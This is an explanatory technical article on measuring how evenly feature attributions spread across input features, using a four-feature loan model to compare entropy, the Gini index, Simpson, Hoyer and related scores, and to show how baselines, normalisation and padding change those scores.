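# Measuring how evenly feature attributions are spread across input dimensions

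## What does it mean for a feature attribution to be balanced?

A feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by assigning each input feature a number for its contribution. One or two features may account for nearly all of the total, or it may be spread across hundreds. An attribution is balanced, or even, when the features share the total about equally. Researchers have proposed several scores for this property, which they use to compare models and to estimate how hard an explanation will be to read.

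### A loan decision with four features

A model, for this purpose, is any function $f$ that turns a list of inputs $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ into a number. Each input is a feature, and $d$ is the number of features. Suppose a lender scores applicants on four of them: yearly income and savings (both in thousands of dollars), years in the current job, and missed payments. The model adds them up with fixed weights,

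$$f(x) = 0.1 \cdot \text{income} + 0.5 \cdot \text{savings} + 0.2 \cdot \text{years} - 1 \cdot \text{missed payments},$$

and the lender approves anyone who scores 5 or more. An applicant with an income of 60, savings of 4, five years in the job and one missed payment scores 6 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 8 and gets the loan.

The four terms of that sum, (6, 2, 1, −1), form an attribution vector, which has one number per feature for a given input and output. Income raised the score by 6 points and the missed payment lowered it by 1. We can read these numbers off the formula of a model that only adds, but a neural network passes its inputs through many nonlinear layers, so there is no such sum to read off. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind the main methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every way of producing an attribution vector rests on assumptions that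 users rarely see.

The loan example already makes one of those assumptions. Crediting income with 6 points compares the applicant with somebody who has no income. The reference input that represents a feature being absent is called the baseline, and *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines an attribution vector as a set of contributions relative to some baseline. The loan example used a baseline of zero for every feature. Suppose the baseline is instead an average applicant, with an income of 50, savings of 2, five years in the job and no missed payments, who scores 7. The model and the decision stay the same, but the attributions become (1, 1, 0, −1), which add up to the one-point gap between the two applicants' scores.

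Other common baselines include a random training example and, for images, a blurred copy of the image. Zero is an awkward baseline for images because it treats black pixels as missing, although a black pixel can matter as much as a white one.

### How the attribution methods work

The gradient takes the least computation of any attribution. It is the partial derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly. For the loan model, it equals the weights (0.1, 0.5, 0.2, −1) for every applicant. In a nonlinear model, the gradient can be close to zero for a feature that mattered a lot, if the function is flat around that input.

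Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the feature's value, $x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$, which gives (6, 2, 1, −1) for the loan. A feature whose value is zero therefore gets an attribution of zero. In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) consider this an advantage when inputs are mostly zeros, because earlier gradient methods tended to assign relevance to components that an app does not contain.

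Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved. Write $g_i(\alpha)$ for the partial derivative with respect to feature $i$ at the point $(1 - \alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x$, which lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along that line. Then

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 g_i(\alpha) \, d\alpha.$$

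The attributions add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 steps.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Write $N$ for the set of all features and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in the subset $S$ are present, for instance with all the others set to the baseline. Then feature $i$ receives

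$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big],$$

which is the average change in output when feature $i$ joins, over all the orders in which the features could arrive. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so beyond about 20 features most users rely on approximations such as those of the SHAP family.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from a neural network's output to its inputs. At each layer, it divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed into it. The most basic rule divides it in proportion to what each of those neurons contributed. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

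Grad-CAM applies to convolutional image networks, whose layers produce stacks of coarse maps of the picture. It weights each map in the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result marks regions of the picture, and its values do not add up to the change in the prediction.

For the loan model with a zero baseline, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and basic LRP all give (6, 2, 1, −1). They agree because the model is linear, and they give different attributions in most real networks.

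### From attributions to shares

To compare how different vectors distribute their total, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, convert attributions into shares. They take absolute values and divide by the sum:

$$p_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} |\phi_j|}.$$

This $p_i$ is the fractional contribution of feature $i$. In the loan example, the absolute values 6, 2, 1 and 1 add up to 10, so the fractional contributions are (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1). Fractional contributions are never negative and always sum to 1, so they formally define a probability distribution. Statisticians have many ways to describe how spread out a distribution is.

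Converting attributions to shares discards their signs. Five years in the job counted in the applicant's favor and the missed payment counted against, yet both have a share of 0.1. The conversion also discards overall size, so (60, 20, 10, −10) has the same shares as (6, 2, 1, −1).

An attribution is least balanced when one feature receives all of it and most balanced when every feature receives an equal share. For the applicant's 8 points, the vector (8, 0, 0, 0) gives all 8 points to income, so the shares are (1, 0, 0, 0). The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) gives each feature a quarter of the total, or $1/d$ for $d$ features. Every other attribution vector over four features lies between these two patterns.

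Attributions for the same input can differ widely in how balanced they are. Melis and colleagues applied gradient times input to one malicious Android app under two detectors. For a standard nonlinear detector, the permission to send text messages had 10.35% of the relevance and the tenth-ranked feature had 3.49%. The other detector was trained with a cap on the weight of any single feature, and its top ten features ranged only from 3.51% to 3.39%.

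Evenness does not depend on which feature has which share. The plain gradient of the loan model gives shares of roughly 0.06, 0.28, 0.11 and 0.56. These are about as uneven as (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), although the largest share belongs to the missed payment instead of income.

### One property, many names

This property goes by several names. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) reviewed the mathematical definitions of explanation properties and found the same term used for different quantities and different terms used for the same quantity. Most terms for how attributions are distributed refer to one end or the other of the same scale.

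| Word | Where it appears | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Evenness, uniformity | Melis and colleagues | features share equally |
| Balance, spread | everyday usage | features share equally |
| Complexity | Bhatt and colleagues | features share equally |
| Sparseness, conciseness | Chalasani and colleagues | a few features hold most |
| Concentration | everyday usage, the opposite of evenness | a few features hold most |

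In ordinary English, a compact explanation is a short one, so "compactness" belongs near the bottom of the table. But Subhash and colleagues use "complexity" and "compactness" for the same property, so whether a higher score means a more or less even spread can only be determined from each formula.

For attributions, "complexity" can also mean effective complexity, the smallest number of top-ranked features that keeps the expected loss of the model's prediction within a set tolerance. Computing it requires running the model, so the attribution vector alone is not enough. When the explanation is itself a function, complexity may refer to how far the function departs from a straight line.

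"Sparse" needs similar care. Melis and colleagues write of sparse attacks, which alter only a few features, and of sparse data, in which most features are zero; neither phrase describes an attribution. Chalasani and colleagues do apply sparseness to attributions, but they also require the attributions of irrelevant or weakly relevant features to be negligible, a condition not shown in the table. A vector that put everything on one irrelevant feature would be maximally concentrated but would fail their definition. The shares alone can show that a few features dominate, but not whether those features are relevant.

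### Why some authors want evenness and others want less of it

Melis and colleagues want attributions to be spread evenly. They use the features of Drebin, an Android malware detector that checks more than a million yes-or-no properties of an app, such as whether it requests a particular permission. An attacker who wants malware to pass as harmless can add unused permissions or code that never runs, but can't change much without risking breaking the malware. A few additions may be enough to fool a detector that depends heavily on a few features, so weighting many features about equally should force the attacker to alter more of them. They present this as an intuition and then test it.

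The argument for low evenness is that it makes explanations easier for people to understand. Chalasani and colleagues also use the example of a loan, where customers, data scientists and regulators would all like a simple explanation of the decision. If most attributions are negligible, the explanation can list only the few that are not. They add that quirks of the training data or procedure often give irrelevant features sizeable attributions, which would clutter the list. Bhatt and colleagues argue that, because human attention is limited, an explanation that uses all $d$ features may be too difficult to understand even if it matches the model well, particularly when $d$ is large.

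So a vector like (2, 2, 2, 2) is desirable under the malware argument and undesirable under the other. The two arguments are about different things, though, since a detector could use hundreds of features while an analyst sees a summary of five.

### Model, reader and method

A score computed from an attribution vector might reflect how the model relies on its features, how much effort a reader needs to understand the explanation, or the tendencies of the method that produced the vector.

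The malware argument is about which features the model relies on, so it holds only if the attribution is faithful, meaning that it agrees with how the model's output changes when features are changed or removed. Bhatt and colleagues and Subhash and colleagues both treat faithfulness as a separate property with its own measures. If a model uses one feature and the attribution method returns four equal numbers, the balance score will be high, but the conclusion about the model will be wrong.

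The score is less closely linked to the reader's effort than the word "complexity" suggests. Subhash and colleagues define complexity as the cognitive effort that an explanation requires, but acknowledge that the computational definitions measure various notions of size. They write that the version based on the entropy of the fractional contributions may or may not match how people think about complexity. For an image, as Bhatt and colleagues point out, the least complex attribution would place everything on a single pixel, and it is hard to see what a reader would learn from that.

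The method's influence is the easiest to overlook, but it can be large, as a two-feature example from Sarpong and Commey shows. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and take the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. The features interact, meaning that the effect of each depends on the value of the other. With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients follows the line where both features equal $\alpha$. The derivative with respect to either feature is also $\alpha$, which integrates to 1/2 from 0 to 1, so the attributions are (1/2, 1/2). Shapley values with the same baseline give the same answer, because neither feature adds anything without the other.

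If the baseline moves to (1, 0), only the second feature differs between the baseline and the input, and Integrated Gradients gives (0, 1). The attribution has gone from perfectly even to perfectly concentrated, although the model, input and output are unchanged. Sarpong and Commey regard each attribution as correct for its own baseline, and they conclude that a disagreement between attributions is informative about the model only to the extent that the choices behind them match. The same caution applies to differences in evenness. If one study uses a black image as its baseline and another uses a blurred one, a gap between their evenness scores may come entirely from the baselines.

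## How is evenness computed from an attribution vector?

Most evenness scores need only the fractional contributions, so anyone with an attribution vector can compute them without rerunning the model. The loan applicant's shares, (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), are few enough to work through by hand. The scores weight large and small shares differently, and for some pairs of vectors, which one is more even depends on the score used.

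Evenness scores measure a property that tests of faithfulness can miss. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, examined two common tests for saliency maps, which are attributions drawn as a heat map over an image. Both tests mask or reveal the image piece by piece, from the most important region to the least, and track the model's output, so only the order of the regions affects the result. When they artificially sharpened one map, making its values far more concentrated without changing their order, its results on both tests stayed the same.

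### Entropy

Bhatt and colleagues define the complexity of an explanation as the Shannon entropy of its shares,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i,$$

where a share of zero contributes nothing. For the loan, the four terms are about 0.306, 0.322, 0.230 and 0.230, which add up to 1.089. The 0.2 share contributes slightly more than the 0.6 share, and each 0.1 share contributes three quarters as much as the 0.6 share.

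Entropy is 0 when one feature has all the attribution and reaches its maximum, $\ln d$, when all $d$ shares are equal. With four features the maximum is 1.386, so the loan attributions' entropy of 1.089 is 0.785 of the maximum. The exponential of the entropy, called the effective number of features, is easier to interpret. Here it is $e^{1.089} \approx 2.97$, so the four shares have about the same entropy as three equal shares.

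In Xplique's *Complexity*, the version that comes with a software library for explaining neural networks, a lower entropy counts as a better explanation.

### The Gini index

Chalasani and colleagues use the Gini index, which economists developed to describe inequality of wealth. Sort the shares from smallest to largest and write $p_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th smallest. Then

$$G = 1 - 2 \sum_{k=1}^{d} p_{(k)} \, \frac{d - k + \tfrac{1}{2}}{d}.$$

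For the loan, the sum is 0.1 × 3.5/4 + 0.1 × 2.5/4 + 0.2 × 1.5/4 + 0.6 × 0.5/4 = 0.30, so $G$ = 0.40. Unlike entropy, the Gini index rises as attributions become more concentrated.

*Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (Sheng, Zhang and Diao, 2025) uses an equivalent form that is easier to picture to compare a model's outputs across demographic groups. When the values sum to 1, this form adds up the gaps between all pairs of values and divides by $d$. The six gaps between the loan shares are 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. They sum to 1.6, and dividing by 4 again gives 0.40.

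The Gini index reaches its maximum, $1 - 1/d$, when a single feature holds all the attribution. With four features the maximum is 0.75, while for an image with thousands of pixels the difference from 1 is negligible. *H-Sets* (2026), a paper on groups of interacting features in image classifiers, and *Smaller is Better* (2025), a paper on pruning the neural networks used in vehicles, both use the formula above but give the maximum as 1.

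### The two scores used for malware detectors

Melis and colleagues took two evenness scores from earlier work. Both use the $m$ largest attributions in absolute value, and $m$ can be smaller than the number of features $d$. In the loan example, $m = d = 4$.

Their score $\mathcal{E}_1$ starts from cumulative shares. Let $F(k)$ be the fraction of the total that the $k$ largest attributions hold together. For the loan, $F$ takes the values 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The faster these climb towards 1, the more concentrated the attributions are, so the score measures how far they fall short of it:

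$$\mathcal{E}_1 = \frac{2}{m-1} \Big[ m - \sum_{k=1}^{m} F(k) \Big].$$

The cumulative shares sum to 3.3, which gives $\mathcal{E}_1$ = (2/3)(4 − 3.3) = 0.467. The score is 0 when one feature has all the attribution and 1 when all features have equal shares.

Although it looks different, $\mathcal{E}_1$ is a rescaled Gini index. To see why, count how often each share appears in the sum of the $F(k)$. The largest share appears in all $d$ cumulative sums, the next largest in $d - 1$ of them, and the smallest only in the last. The sum therefore equals

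$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{d} F(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} i \, p_{(i)},$$

with the shares again sorted from smallest to largest. The same quantity appears in the form of the Gini index that Xplique's *Sparseness* gives, which for shares that sum to 1 is

$$G = \frac{2T}{d} - \frac{d+1}{d}.$$

Solving for $T$ gives $T = (dG + d + 1)/2$. Putting this into the definition of $\mathcal{E}_1$ gives

$$\mathcal{E}_1 = \frac{2}{d-1} \Big[ d - \frac{dG + d + 1}{2} \Big] = \frac{d - 1 - dG}{d-1} = 1 - \frac{d}{d-1} \, G.$$

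For the loan, 1 − (4/3)(0.40) = 0.467, as before. The largest possible Gini index is $(d-1)/d$, so by the identity, $\mathcal{E}_1$ is 1 minus the ratio of the Gini index to its maximum. For vectors of the same length, reporting both scores therefore adds no information. Melis and colleagues and Chalasani and colleagues measure the same quantity, but one score rises as attributions become more even and the other falls.

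The other score, $\mathcal{E}_2$, uses only the total and the largest value:

$$\mathcal{E}_2 = \frac{1}{m} \cdot \frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|}{\max_i |\phi_i|} = \frac{1}{m \, \max_i p_i}.$$

For the loan, $\mathcal{E}_2$ is 1/(4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.417. When one feature has all the attribution, $\mathcal{E}_2$ is $1/m$, so its lowest value with four features is 0.25.

For saliency maps, Gomez and colleagues propose dividing the largest value by the mean, which is the reciprocal of $\mathcal{E}_2$. This would give 0.6/0.25 = 2.4 for the loan, but they first rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, which changes the result to 3.33. On a dataset of bird photographs, they report 5.28 for Grad-CAM, so the average rescaled value was about a fifth of the largest.

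### Scores built on squared shares

Simpson's index, a measure of diversity in ecology, starts from the sum of the squared shares. That sum is the probability that two random draws from the shares pick the same feature. Subtracting it from 1 gives the probability of picking two different features, and a correction factor stretches the result so that equal shares score 1:

$$\frac{d}{d-1} \Big( 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i^2 \Big).$$

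For the loan, the squares add up to 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42, and (4/3)(0.58) = 0.773.

The Hoyer measure compares the sum of the absolute values, known as the L1 norm, with the square root of the sum of their squares, the L2 norm:

$$\text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{d} - L_1 / L_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}.$$

Shares have an L1 norm of 1, and the loan's L2 norm is $\sqrt{0.42}$, or 0.648. The Hoyer measure is therefore (2 − 1.543)/(2 − 1) = 0.457, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one feature has all the attribution. For a fixed number of features, the Hoyer measure and Simpson's index both depend only on the sum of squares, so they rank vectors in opposite orders.

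| Score | Loan shares | One feature holds all | All four equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy complexity | 1.089 | 0 | 1.386 |
| Entropy divided by ln 4 | 0.785 | 0 | 1 |
| Normalized Simpson | 0.773 | 0 | 1 |
| $\mathcal{E}_1$ | 0.467 | 0 | 1 |
| $\mathcal{E}_2$ | 0.417 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Gini index | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Hoyer measure | 0.457 | 1 | 0 |

Four of the scores equal 1 for perfectly even attributions, yet they still range from 0.417 to 0.785 for the same loan. An evenness of 0.5 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which formula produced it.

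### The six criteria of Hurley and Rickard

One way to choose a formula is to list the properties it should have and check which candidates have them. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, did this for signal processing, where a signal is sparse when a few coefficients carry most of the energy. They took four criteria from the economist Hugh Dalton's 1920 work on income inequality and two from a 2004 paper on speech signals. The criteria are named as if each coefficient were a person and its size were that person's wealth.

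Each case below starts from the absolute attributions of the loan, (6, 2, 1, 1), with a Gini index of 0.40.

| Criterion | Requirement | Case | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving some of a larger value to a smaller one, without reversing their order, lowers concentration | (5, 3, 1, 1) | 0.35 |
| Scaling | Multiplying every value by the same positive number changes nothing | (60, 20, 10, 10) | 0.40 |
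| Rising Tide | Adding the same amount to every value lowers concentration | (16, 12, 11, 11) | 0.08 |
| Cloning | Duplicating the whole vector changes nothing | (6, 6, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.40 |
| Bill Gates | Once one value is large enough, raising it further increases concentration | (16, 2, 1, 1) | 0.575 |
| Babies | Adding a value of zero increases concentration | (6, 2, 1, 1, 0) | 0.52 |

Hurley and Rickard checked fifteen measures against six criteria. They proved each case where a measure met a criterion and usually gave a counterexample where it did not. Only the Gini index met all six.

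| Measure | Criteria met, according to Hurley and Rickard |
|---|---|
| Gini index | all six |
| Hoyer measure | all except Cloning |
| L2 norm divided by L1 norm | Robin Hood, Scaling, Bill Gates |
| Kurtosis (sum of fourth powers over the squared sum of squares) | Scaling, Rising Tide, Bill Gates |
| Narrowest range that holds a set fraction of the values | Scaling, Cloning, Bill Gates |
| Number of zeros | Scaling, Babies |
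| Norm with an exponent between 0 and 1; sum of tanh terms; Gaussian entropy | Robin Hood, Rising Tide |
| L1 norm; sum of logarithms | Rising Tide |
| Number of values below a threshold | Babies |
| Sum with a negative exponent | Bill Gates |
| Two versions of Shannon entropy | none |

Any measure that meets Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning also meets the other three criteria. Hurley and Rickard prove that Robin Hood and Scaling together imply Bill Gates, and that adding Cloning implies Babies. Robin Hood and Scaling also imply Rising Tide. For example, adding 10 to each of the loan attributions (6, 2, 1, 1) gives (16, 12, 11, 11), and scaling that back to the original total of 10 gives (3.2, 2.4, 2.2, 2.2). The net effect is a Robin Hood transfer that moves 2.8 from the largest value to the three smaller ones.

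Given this overlap, Hurley and Rickard must be mistaken in listing the L2 norm divided by the L1 norm as meeting Robin Hood and Scaling but failing Rising Tide. In the loan example, adding 10 to each value lowers the ratio from 0.648 to 0.507, as Rising Tide requires. This drop follows from the same inequality that Hurley and Rickard use to prove that the Hoyer measure meets Rising Tide.

### Testing the entropy of Bhatt and colleagues

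Their conclusion about Shannon entropy doesn't apply to explanations because they tested different formulas. One version squares the coefficients before turning them into shares, and the other doesn't turn them into shares at all, whereas Bhatt and colleagues use absolute values. The result for the squared version is also doubtful. Its formula divides by the total energy, so multiplying every coefficient by the same number cannot change it, yet the table lists it as failing Scaling. The formula also rises as coefficients become more even, which is the wrong direction for a measure of sparsity.

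Squaring the attributions can make entropy violate the Robin Hood criterion, which says that moving part of a larger value to a smaller one should increase evenness. For example, moving 0.4 from the 2 to the 1 in (10, 2, 1) gives (10, 1.6, 1.4). Entropy should rise, but with squared values it falls from 0.215 to 0.208, because the transfer shrinks the sum of the two smaller squares and leaves the 10 with a larger share of the total. With absolute values, entropy rises from 0.687 to 0.700.

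The entropy of absolute shares always rises after a Robin Hood transfer, because $-p \ln p$ is concave. Scaling leaves the shares unchanged, so entropy complexity meets the Robin Hood, Scaling, Rising Tide and Bill Gates criteria. It fails Cloning, because duplicating the loan vector raises the entropy by $\ln 2$, from 1.089 to 1.782. It also fails Babies, because adding a feature with no attribution leaves the entropy at 1.089.

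Dividing the entropy by $\ln d$ satisfies Babies but not Cloning. Duplicating the loan's attributions raises the normalized entropy from 0.785 to 0.857. Subtracting the entropy from $\ln d$ satisfies both criteria. The loan scores 1.386 − 1.089 = 0.297 before and after duplication, and adding a zero raises the score to 0.521. Economists call this difference the Theil index, and it meets all six criteria.

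The Gini index was therefore the only success among the fifteen measures that Hurley and Rickard tried, but other measures can also succeed. Sheng and colleagues discuss one, the PQ Index, which compares two norms of a vector. Its simplest version is $1 - L_1/(\sqrt{d} \, L_2)$, which equals 0.228 for the loan. This is the Hoyer measure without the final rescaling that raises its maximum to 1.

Because of that rescaling, the Hoyer measure is not invariant under Cloning. Duplicating the loan vector leaves the PQ Index at 0.228 but lowers the Hoyer measure from 0.457 to 0.353. Rescaling the Gini index has the same effect. Duplication leaves the index itself at 0.40 but raises its rescaled form $\mathcal{E}_1$ from 0.467 to 0.543. Hurley and Rickard would like a measure to equal 1 in the most concentrated case, but no measure can do this at every length and also meet all six criteria, because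 Babies requires (1, 0, 0) to score higher than (1, 0), although both are fully concentrated.

The remaining two scores fail one criterion each. Normalized Simpson fails Cloning, and $\mathcal{E}_2$ fails Robin Hood because transfers among the smaller features do not affect it. For example, $\mathcal{E}_2$ is 0.417 for both (6, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 1.5, 1.5, 1).

### When the scores rank vectors in opposite orders

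The vectors A = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and B = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) each give attributions for four features. In A, one feature has most of the attribution and the other three have small, equal shares. In B, two features split the attribution equally and the other two have none.

| Score | A: (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | B: (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | More even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy complexity | 0.940 | 0.693 | A |
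| Gini index | 0.45 | 0.50 | A |
| $\mathcal{E}_1$ | 0.400 | 0.333 | A |
| Normalized Simpson | 0.640 | 0.667 | B |
| Hoyer measure | 0.613 | 0.586 | B |
| $\mathcal{E}_2$ | 0.357 | 0.500 | B |

Small shares have a large effect on entropy. Each 0.1 in A contributes 0.230, so the three together contribute 0.691 of the 0.940 total. In the sum of squares, each contributes only 0.01, while the 0.7 contributes 0.49 of the 0.52 total. $\mathcal{E}_2$ does not use the small shares, and A has the larger maximum.

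The Gini index weights shares by rank. In the sum $T$, the four shares have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, from largest to smallest. From A to B, the largest share falls by 0.2, the next rises by 0.4, and the other two fall by 0.1 each. $T$ changes by −0.8 + 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so concentration as measured by the Gini index rises. If the shares are squared instead, the largest square falls by 0.24, the next rises by 0.24, and the two small squares drop to zero. The sum of squares therefore falls by 0.02, which means lower concentration.

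A single formula connects several of these scores and shows where the ranking flips. The effective number of features of order $q$ is

$$N_q = \Big( \sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i^q \Big)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

At $q = 0$, the effective number is the number of features with a nonzero share. It approaches the exponential of the entropy as $q$ approaches 1, equals 1 divided by the sum of squared shares at $q = 2$, and approaches 1 divided by the largest share, which is $m$ times $\mathcal{E}_2$, as $q$ goes to infinity. A higher order gives more weight to the largest shares. Vector B has an effective number of 2 at every order because its two nonzero shares are equal. Vector A has 4, 2.56, 1.92 and 1.43 in these four cases, so it drops below B between $q = 1$ and $q = 2$.

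Comparing cumulative shares shows in advance whether such a disagreement is possible. A's are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and B's are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. A's first value is higher than B's, but its second and third are lower, so scores can disagree about which vector is more even. The loan's cumulative shares are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The first is lower than A's and the rest are equal, so Robin Hood transfers can turn A into the loan vector, and every score that meets that criterion ranks the loan vector as more even.

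The choice of score also affects how large a difference in evenness appears, even when both scores give the same order. Melis and colleagues compared their standard and weight-capped detectors on an app from the Plankton malware family. $\mathcal{E}_1$ was 60.74% for the standard detector and 63.14% for the capped one, which suggests almost no difference, but $\mathcal{E}_2$ was 25.84% and 52.70%. $\mathcal{E}_2$ roughly doubled because the largest relevance roughly halved, from 1.89% of the total to 0.93%. The rest of the distribution changed much less.

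The six criteria do not determine which ranking of A and B is right. Both vectors have four features, so Cloning and Babies do not apply, and entropy, Gini, Simpson and Hoyer all meet the other four criteria. Choosing between the rankings means deciding whether three minor features matter more than the gap between 0.7 and 0.5.

### Do criteria from economics and signal processing suit explanations?

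The argument for applying measures of wealth inequality to attributions is that explanations resemble signals. Hurley and Rickard point out that inequality of wealth in economics corresponds to efficiency of representation in a signal. If a few coefficients carry most of the energy, an engineer can discard the rest and lose little. Similarly, an explanation can list only the top few features and lose little if they carry most of the attribution. $F(k)$ gives the fraction of the total attribution that the top $k$ features cover. Chalasani and colleagues chose the Gini index partly because of the properties that Hurley and Rickard had established.

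Robin Hood and Scaling are hard to object to for attributions, at least as a definition of evenness. Scaling lets us compare a model that outputs probabilities with one that outputs scores in the hundreds. Cloning is useful for comparing models with different numbers of inputs, since otherwise a longer vector could look more or less even just because of its length.

Cloning is a poor fit, though, if the score is meant to represent a reader's effort. An explanation with eight features in four identical pairs takes longer to read than one with four. Both have the same Gini index, but the effective number of features based on entropy doubles from 2.97 to 5.94. Babies has a similar problem, because adding a feature with no attribution raises the loan's Gini index from 0.40 to 0.52 even though a reader would see the same four features. Entropy fails both criteria, so it may be the better guide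 to how much there is to read. Hurley and Rickard call Cloning "somewhat controversial" and accept that some applications may not need it.

The comparison with wealth has another weakness, which affects every score. People are distinct units, but what counts as a separate feature depends on how someone prepared the data. Suppose the lender's table contains income twice, in dollars and in euros, and the attribution method splits income's share equally between the two columns. The shares become (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), so the Gini index falls from 0.40 to 0.24 and the entropy rises from 1.089 to 1.505, even though the decision still depends on the same four facts about the applicant.

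None of the criteria came from studying people who read explanations. *H-Sets* still treats the Gini index as a measure of how comprehensible an explanation is, and *Smaller is Better* links higher values to explanations that are easier for people to understand. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for object detection, makes a similar claim for the ratio of the largest value to the mean, arguing that a focused map reduces the user's mental load. Gomez and colleagues, who discuss the same ratio, argue that concentration could make a map easier to understand, but that only an experiment with users can show how much.

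## How do normalisation and preprocessing change the score?

Before applying a formula, an analyst must decide how to handle negative values, which zeros to count and what resolution to use for a map. For the loan applicant's attributions, (6, 2, 1, −1), ordinary choices can lower the Gini index from 0.40 to 0.20 or raise it to 0.73, even though the lender's model and decision stay the same.

### Negative attributions

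Fractional contributions ignore signs because they use absolute values, and Hurley and Rickard likewise compute every measure from magnitudes. Someone who only wants to know what supported the approval might keep only the positive attributions. Setting the −1 to zero gives (6, 2, 1, 0), which lowers the entropy from 1.089 to 0.849 and raises the Gini index from 0.40 to 0.53. Deleting the feature leaves (6, 2, 1), which also has an entropy of 0.849 but a Gini index of 0.37. By the Gini index, the positive attributions are therefore less even than the original four if the fourth feature still counts towards $d$, and more even if it does not.

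The Gini formula does not work on signed attributions, because positive and negative values can nearly cancel in the denominator. For example, the vector (6, −2, −2, −1) sums to 1 and scores 6.25, although the maximum for four non-negative values is 0.75.

Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest value from every attribution, which removes negative values, and then divides by the range. It is the default in *Entropy* from xaitk-saliency, a toolkit for saliency maps. The loan attributions become (1, 0.43, 0.29, 0), with an entropy of 0.960. The missed payment now has no share, while a feature with an attribution of zero would get a scaled value of 1/7. Adding four such features raises the entropy to 1.629, although they had no effect on the decision.

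### Stretching the scale to end at 1

Raw entropy depends on the base of the logarithm. The loan's entropy is 1.089 with natural logarithms and 1.571 bits with base 2. Dividing by the maximum entropy in the same base removes this difference.

The matching correction for the Gini index divides the index by its maximum, $1 - 1/d$. PyTorch Geometric, a library for graph neural networks, includes this correction in *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.functional.gini*.

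For the loan, the corrected index is 0.533. The index equals 1 minus $\mathcal{E}_1$, so it fails Cloning just as $\mathcal{E}_1$ does. The correction makes the ranges comparable, but the scores are no longer comparable across sizes. Hurley and Rickard note that normalising a measure to meet one criterion generally breaks another. They defend Cloning by arguing that a measure should converge as more values are drawn from the same distribution.

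For the Gini index, the conflict mostly affects tables with few features. The correction raises the score by a third with four features, by 1% with 100, and by almost nothing for an image. Normalised entropy has a problem that persists with many features. Each duplication of the features adds the same amount to the entropy and to its maximum, so their ratio approaches 1 however uneven the original attributions were. If 100 pixels of a 224 × 224 image (0.2% of the total) share all the attribution equally, the Gini index is 0.998, but the normalised entropy is only 0.43.

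BEExAI, a Python library for comparing explanation methods, divides the entropy by $d$ instead of $\ln d$. BEExAI's *Metrics* correctly describes the result as a score between 0 and 1, but the maximum is $(\ln d)/d$, which peaks at about 0.366 when $d = 3$ and shrinks as more features are added. The loan scores 0.272, while 20 features with equal shares score 0.150 and so appear less complex. Dividing by $d$ doesn't change the ranking of vectors of the same length, but across datasets, the number of columns can affect the score more than how the attributions are spread.

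### Padding and other zeros

Adding four features with zero attribution to the loan leaves the raw entropy at 1.089. The normalized entropy falls from 0.785 to 0.524, and the Gini index rises from 0.40 to 0.70. If zeros extend a vector from $d$ entries to $D$, the new index $G'$ follows from the old one:

$$1 - G' = \frac{d}{D} \, (1 - G).$$

Padding can change the Gini index of attributions for text. Software often pads texts to a common length so that a model can process them together. Suppose two reviews are padded to 128 tokens, one with 10 real tokens and the other with 100, and each has equal attributions on its real tokens and zeros on the padding. Their Gini indices are 0.92 and 0.22, and the difference comes entirely from the lengths of the reviews.

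Blank borders have the same effect on images. Placing a 200 × 200 photograph in a 224 × 224 black frame raises the Gini index from 0.50 to 0.60 if the frame has no attribution. Gradient times input is always zero in the frame when black is coded as zero, but the plain gradient may not be, so the same frame can change the two methods' scores by different amounts.

Padding should be removed before scoring because it contains no information that the model could have used. Zeros for real input features should stay. If the lender's model had ignored savings, for example, that zero would be part of how it reached the decision and should count in the score.

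### Keeping only the largest values

Some studies score only the $m$ largest attributions. Keeping the top two for the loan, (6, 2), lowers the Gini index from 0.40 to 0.25 and the raw entropy from 1.089 to 0.562. The lower Gini index suggests a more even vector, but the lower entropy suggests a more concentrated one.

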